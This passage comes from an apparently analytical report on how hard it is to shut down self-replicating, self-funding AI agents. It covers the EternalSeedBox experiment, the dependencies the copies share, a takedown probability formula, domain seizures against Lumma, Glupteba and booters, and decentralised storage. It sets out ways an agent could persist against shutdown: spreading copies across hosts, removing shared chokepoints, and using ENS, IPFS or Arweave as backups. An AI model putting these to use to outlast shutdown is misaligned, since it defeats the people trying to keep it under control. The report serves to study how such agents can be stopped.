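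In the other run, the servers received income whenever the group was small enough for the test computer to handle. There were 268 births and 190 deaths in 510 days, and for most of that time between 40 and 80 servers were running. New copies therefore started faster than old ones ended, as the persistence condition requires. But Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the rent, because a fault in the test network lost about half the payments. They acknowledge that this is far more than such servers could earn in practice. The servers also ended because they ran out of money, not because anyone removed them, so the run can't show how the group would cope with hosts trying to shut it down.

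Servers could also inherit different levels of caution, which set how much money they kept in reserve before creating a child server. The less cautious half created children about 50% faster in good times and died slightly less often in bad ones, although the researchers had expected cautious servers to do better when income stopped. If that held for real agents, the survivors would tend to be the ones that copied themselves most readily.

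### What the copies still share

EternalSeedBox has no leader and can survive the loss of any one server, but it rents all its servers from the same marketplace, SporeStack. If SporeStack refused its orders, no more children would start and the existing servers would disappear as their leases ran out. If SporeStack deleted the servers, they would all stop at once.

The servers' shared code offers an even quicker way to stop them. Every server checks one online repository each minute and runs any new version it finds without verifying who wrote it, so whoever controls the repository could shut down the whole group in minutes with a single change. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this update system with a vote. They kept it during development because it let them repair every server at once, and other developers will be tempted to keep something similar for the same reason.

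The copies can also share funds. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy has its own wallet, all copies use one wallet, or each copy has its own wallet but pays a share of its surplus into a common one. If all copies use one wallet, the developer can restrain them by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements with a common wallet to appear first because they let developers profit. A profit-seeking developer may therefore release agents that are easier to stop than those an idealistic developer would release.

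The formula for P(stop) shows how much a shared supplier matters. An agent runs n complete copies with different hosts, each of which would remove its copy in a given month with probability p. All the copies also depend on one shared thing, such as a wallet, an interface or a model account, that somebody would cut off with probability s. If these events are independent, then

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − pⁿ)

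With p = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the probability is 0.44 for one copy, about 0.33 for two, and 0.301 for four. More copies bring it closer to 0.3 but never below. After the second or third copy, it makes almost no difference whether the agent rents from another host or the people trying to stop it persuade one more host to refuse.

As with banned model accounts, removing copies faster doesn't help much if the agent can replace them within minutes. Each move would cost the agent a little money and might lose some of its work. That could ruin an agent that barely breaks even, but one with savings could keep moving for months.

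In a market with many owners, an agent's copies can therefore stay ahead of takedowns that come one host at a time. A takedown aimed at something the copies share may still stop them, depending on how carefully the maker has separated them. Makers have not been careful in the projects documented so far. Automaton uses one cloud, Spore.fun uses one cloud and one model, and EternalSeedBox uses one marketplace and one repository. The makers could remove some of these shared dependencies, but each separation adds expense or inconvenience. Separate wallets must be funded separately, and without a shared source of updates, the maker can't repair all the copies from one place.

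## Domain seizures, hosting takedowns and decentralised storage

An agent that sells to the public needs a place where customers can find it, usually a website with a domain name. Several companies can disable a domain name. Tornado Cash lost its website within days of the sanctions. Police and technology companies have seized criminals' domains for years, so researchers have measured how long the effect lasts.

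### From a name to a machine

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical addresses. When someone types example.com, the browser sends the name to a resolver, a lookup service that the user's internet provider often runs. The resolver queries the registry, the organisation that manages .com, to find which name server holds the details of example.com. The resolver then gets the numerical address from that name server and passes it to the browser, which connects to the machine there.

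*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes the businesses behind this system. Each registry sets the terms for its ending and keeps the list of active names. Registrars sell the names to customers. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, accredits the registrars that sell names under general endings such as .com. Country endings such as .de follow local rules, and their registries have no contract with ICANN about abuse.

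| Who | What they can do | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar or registry | Delete the name, suspend it, or point it at another server | The machine and its numerical address |
| Web host | Remove the files or switch off the machine | The name, which its owner can point at another host |
| Resolver or internet provider | Refuse to look up the name for its own users | The website, for everyone else |
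| Court | Order any of these companies to act, if it has jurisdiction over them | Whatever depends on companies elsewhere |

Investigators often point a seized domain name at their own server, known as a sinkhole. This cuts the criminals off from the infected computers and shows investigators which ones are still trying to connect.

Suspending a domain name can hurt an innocent owner. If hackers hide a phishing page on a bakery's website, suspending the domain name would take the whole site offline, so the host or the bakery has to remove the page instead. A host can also do more than a registrar against an agent that runs on the same machine as its website, because switching off the machine stops both the agent and the site.

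### What registrars have to do

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN (2024) has required its registrars to act promptly to stop or disrupt "DNS abuse". Com Laude's *Global Amendment to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement (RAA)* explains that the duty starts when a registrar receives "actionable evidence". The duty covers malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly sending people to fake websites), and spam that delivers any of these.

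The duty doesn't cover abuses in a website's content, according to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*. A registrar would therefore have to act against an agent that used its domain to control hijacked computers, but probably not against one that promoted a worthless token. Resisting shutdown isn't DNS abuse, though the registrar could still drop such a customer under its own terms.

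ICANN (2024) reported in June that its enforcement had led registrars to suspend 2,528 names and disable 328 phishing websites in the first two months. According to a study cited by Nosyk and colleagues, criminals registered 725,000 blocklisted names in a single year. ICANN's figures are small by comparison, but they exclude any action registrars took without pressure from ICANN. DNSRF's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025) finds that the handling of abuse has improved since the change but that gaps remain.

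Criminals often register domain names in batches, so suspending one leaves the rest working. In August 2026, the GNSO, the ICANN body that develops policy for general domain endings such as .com, published eight preliminary recommendations on this problem (GNSO, 2026). Under the proposal, a registrar with actionable evidence against one name would have to investigate the same customer's other names (CADE, *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*). CENTR (2026) expected the process to take 18 months from January 2026, so the rule is unlikely to bind anyone before the middle of 2027. It would do little against an agent that bought each name from a different registrar.

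A registry can act on every domain name under its ending, whichever registrar sold it. Murphy (2024), in *Verisign agrees to .com takedown rules*, reports that Verisign, the American company that runs .com, agreed to deal with abusive names under its next contract with ICANN.

Making domain names harder to buy may prevent more abuse than suspending them faster. Nosyk and colleagues examined about 28,000 names that criminals had registered for phishing. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious names, and strict conditions on who could register were associated with 63% fewer. Registrars that let customers' software open accounts or buy names automatically, which would also help an AI agent, had about five times as many malicious names as others.

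These are correlations, and some of the abuse would have moved elsewhere. When China's registry raised the minimum price of a .cn name from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its conditions, spammers switched to other domain endings. Nosyk and colleagues also found that the speed of takedowns made little difference to where phishers registered domains, probably because a phishing page can collect valuable passwords within hours. Speed should matter more against an agent that needs the same customers to come back every week.

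### Lumma Stealer: 2,300 domains and a return within weeks

Lumma Stealer is malicious software that copies passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers. Its developer, based in Russia, rents it to other criminals by subscription. In the two months to 16 May 2025, Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers.

Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) describes the operation against Lumma. Microsoft filed a legal action on 13 May and used an order from a federal court in Georgia to seize, suspend or block about 2,300 domains. The US Justice Department seized Lumma's central control system, and the cybercrime centres of Europol and Japan had local parts of the network suspended. Six companies helped, including Cloudflare, whose service sits between many websites and their visitors, and the Japanese registry GMO. More than 1,300 of the domains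 were to be redirected to Microsoft's sinkholes.

On 19 May the government seized two domains where Lumma's customers logged in. According to the Justice Department, the administrators announced three new domains the next day, and the government seized those a day later. The authorities could move this fast because they were already watching the group and had judges ready to approve warrants.

Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) reports that Lumma's network was growing again within weeks of the takedown, and that the number of accounts it targeted was back to its usual level between June and July. Lumma's developer wrote on a criminal forum that the authorities had wiped the main server's disks twice, but hadn't taken the server itself because it was in a country beyond their reach. Afterwards the group relied much less on Cloudflare and more on Russian data centres, which were less likely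 to cooperate in a second takedown.

Trend Micro saw only a slight dip in targeted accounts in May, but this may understate the operation's effect because the company counted attempts against its own customers. Computers already infected had lost contact with Lumma's servers, so some thefts probably failed even while new attempts continued.

Lumma suffered more when someone published the identities of its alleged core members in autumn 2025. Trend Micro saw a marked decline in activity as many of Lumma's customers moved to rival products. But activity began rising again in the week of 20 October, and CyberInsider cites data from the security company Bitdefender showing Lumma spreading worldwide again.

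### Glupteba: a forwarding address nobody can erase

Glupteba was a botnet of Windows computers that its operators used to steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency and sell access to victims' internet connections. Infected computers used domain names to find the servers that controlled them. If those servers stopped responding, the computers searched the Bitcoin blockchain for a replacement name, which the operators could publish in an ordinary transaction.

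Google moved against the Glupteba botnet in December 2021. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* lists its removals over the previous year, including about 63 million Google Docs that spread the malware and 1,183 Google accounts. Google then worked with Cloudflare and hosting companies to take down servers and put warning pages in front of the malicious domains. It also sued two people it believed to be in Russia. Google warned that the operators would probably use the Bitcoin backup to regain control.

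Nozomi Networks (2022), a security company, later searched the entire Bitcoin blockchain for Glupteba's messages. The campaign that was active when Google acted ended that same month, after only about two months. Nozomi Networks attributes its short duration to Google's efforts. A new campaign began in June 2022, using more Bitcoin addresses and ten times as many servers on Tor, a network that hides where a server is.

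Nozomi Networks says the Glupteba botnet returned on a much larger scale, whereas Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reported in November 2022 that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78% in a year. Both can be true, because Nozomi Networks counted the addresses and servers the operators had set up, while Google counted victims, which is the better measure of harm. Google had an interest in showing that its lawsuit worked, but it admitted that the operators were active again on devices and platforms outside its control.

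The botnet's operators stored only the name of their server on the blockchain. Investigators could not delete that name or, without the operators' secret key, replace it with the name of their own server. But the operators still had to find someone to host the server, and the infected computers read the blockchain through ordinary websites, which Nozomi Networks advises companies to block. Investigators could also use the blockchain's permanent record to reconstruct more than three years of the operators' activity.

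Lumma came back within weeks without an unerasable backup address, while Glupteba took about six months with one. Two cases can't establish a rule, and Google had also removed many of the accounts that spread Glupteba. Still, such an address evidently isn't necessary for a quick return and doesn't guarantee one.

### How long takedowns last

The most careful measurements concern booters, websites that flood a target with traffic for a fee until it goes offline. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed two rounds of seizures by American, British and Dutch police in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets. The team also ran the page that visitors to the seized domains landed on, so it could count those visitors.

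| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Seized domains registered in the US | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer | Minimal |

The second round's apparent complete failure partly reflects which sites it targeted. Nine of the 11 had already come back from the first round, so the police were mostly seizing domains from operators who had shown they wouldn't give up. The 23 booters that never returned after December are a real success, even if their customers could go elsewhere.

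Most of the returning sites used nearly the same name with a different ending, and operators announced the new names to customers on Telegram. The new sites still had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. A booter that came back after 19 hours in December and had its domain seized again in May was online for over 99% of the time between the two seizures, but it had lost most of its visitors. The market recovered faster than the individual sites. Vu and colleagues estimate that the seizures affected the worldwide number of attacks for about six weeks at most.

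Some operators prepare for domain seizures. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one booter (a DDoS-for-hire service) had a new domain among the world's million most popular within three days of the December 2018 seizures. Someone had registered that domain six months before the police acted.

Search engines can make a returning site harder to find. British police sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and booters have almost disappeared from search results. Browsers can also warn users. Google's Safe Browsing, which checks addresses and downloads for several browsers, warned 3.5 million users before they downloaded a malicious file connected with Glupteba.

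Ordinary phishing domain names get much less attention than booters. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that they stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after they were detected, and that names imitating a known one lasted 23 days. In a Chinese study that Nosyk and colleagues cite, most registrars suspended gambling and pornography sites within 24 hours, so the delay elsewhere probably reflects priorities more than technology.

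### Names and files without a registrar

Several projects try to remove these chokepoints. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) records names in smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The owner of a name can point it to a wallet or a file, and no registrar can suspend the name. Files are usually too big to store on Ethereum, so ENS names often point to files on the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS).

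IPFS is a network of computers that store and share files. A file's address is a hash of its contents, so a reader can fetch the file from any computer that has a copy and check that nobody has altered it. But IPFS doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep a copy, and the file becomes unavailable if the last computer storing it goes offline.

Filecoin and Arweave pay people to keep copies of files. On Filecoin, a customer pays storage operators for an agreed period, and the operators must regularly prove that they still hold the file. Arweave charges one upfront fee and uses part of it to pay operators over the following decades. It aims to store files permanently, but that depends on the payments continuing to cover the operators' costs.

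| System | What is hard to remove | What others can still remove or block |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Name Service | The name and the record of what it points to | The file or website it points to |
| IPFS | A file that many unconnected people keep | Each host's copy, and access through each gateway |
| Filecoin | A file that several operators hold, for as long as someone pays | Each operator's copy, and access through each gateway |
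| Arweave | A file that many operators hold, with no renewal to pay | Each operator's copy, and access through each gateway |

Most browsers can't open IPFS files directly. They need a gateway, which is an ordinary website that fetches the file and displays it. Karapapas, Pittaras and colleagues (2025) note in *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* that IPFS has no official way to delete a file and that only some gateways block particular files. However, the paid hosts they examined are all registered companies.

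Governments can also block a gateway. During the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, the Spanish government tried to suppress a voting app that used IPFS. Matter and Tran (2025), in *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System*, report that it blocked only the domain of a popular gateway, gateway.ipfs.io, and didn't try to block IPFS itself. People who ran their own IPFS software could still get the files, but presumably most voters didn't run it. The block also cut off everything else that people in Spain read through that gateway.

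### How many hosts are really behind IPFS

Most of IPFS runs on rented machines in a few companies' data centres. Balduf, Keizer and colleagues (2023), in *The Cloud Strikes Back*, mapped the network 101 times in spring 2023 and found nearly 80% of its core computers in commercial clouds. Three cloud companies hosted 51.9% of them. Cloud machines also held 82% of the content with ENS names. Cloudflare had half of the addresses through which ordinary domain names led to IPFS files.

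An earlier study, *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022), estimated that less than 2.3% of the network was in the cloud. Its figure differs from Balduf and colleagues' mainly because it counted every IP address seen over a long period. Home computers change their addresses often, so the same one could be counted many times. Balduf and colleagues counted the computers in each snapshot and averaged the results, which is a better guide to who is running the network at a given moment.

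The files are concentrated too. *Studying the workload of a fully decentralized Web3 system* (2022) found that a small set of providers supplied most of the content. But Balduf and colleagues found at least one copy outside the cloud for about 77% of the files they checked. Those files would in principle survive if every cloud company deleted its copies, although perhaps on a single home computer that is switched off at night.

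Someone who controls part of the internet's routing could also block files without asking any host. In Matter and Tran's simulations, one hostile network operator could make over 75% of the files unreachable for more than 57% of the computers requesting them, but it could block only 0.5% to 8% of files for everyone. A government could therefore block a file for its own citizens much more easily than it could make the file unavailable worldwide.

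These figures all concern access to files that somebody has already identified. IPFS has no equivalent of a registrar who receives complaints, so anyone who wants a file taken down has to find and persuade each host and gateway separately. That is possible when three companies hold all the copies, but much harder when enthusiasts keep copying the file because somebody wants it removed.

### What an agent loses with its name

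An agent keeps running after it loses its domain, just as it does after an X suspension, and some agents, such as tee_hee_he, need no website at all. The domain names of an agent's suppliers matter more to its survival. Agents on Conway Cloud presumably find Conway's servers by domain name, so a registrar that suspended that name could cut off all of them until they received a new address, which an agent with locked code might never receive. However, the suspension would also affect all of Conway's harmless customers, and a registrar would need a strong reason to do it.

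An agent that sells through a website is hurt by losing its domain name mainly because it loses customers. Suppose the agent that earns $200 a week gets all its orders through its website. It returns under a new name but loses 80 to 90% of its visitors, as the booters did. If its income falls in proportion, it earns $20 to $40 a week against weekly costs of $168, and savings of $1,000 would last seven or eight weeks. The booters also had Telegram channels to announce their new names, so an agent without a second way to reach its customers might do worse.

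An ENS name would be of limited help to such an agent if its customers are people, because they still need a gateway and find most things through search engines. It would be more useful if the customers are other programs, which can look up the agent's new location on the blockchain without a browser and keep buying. The ERC-8004 register can serve the same purpose, since an agent can update the address listed in its entry. But other programs still spend very little on agents' services.

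Decentralised storage protects an agent against the loss of its machine. A replacement machine can load the agent's code and memory from IPFS or Arweave, even if GitHub has banned the agent's maker. Anyone can read files on these networks, so the agent has to encrypt anything private, including its passwords. If the only decryption key was in the lost machine's TEE, the encrypted files will survive but can't be opened, even by the replacement.
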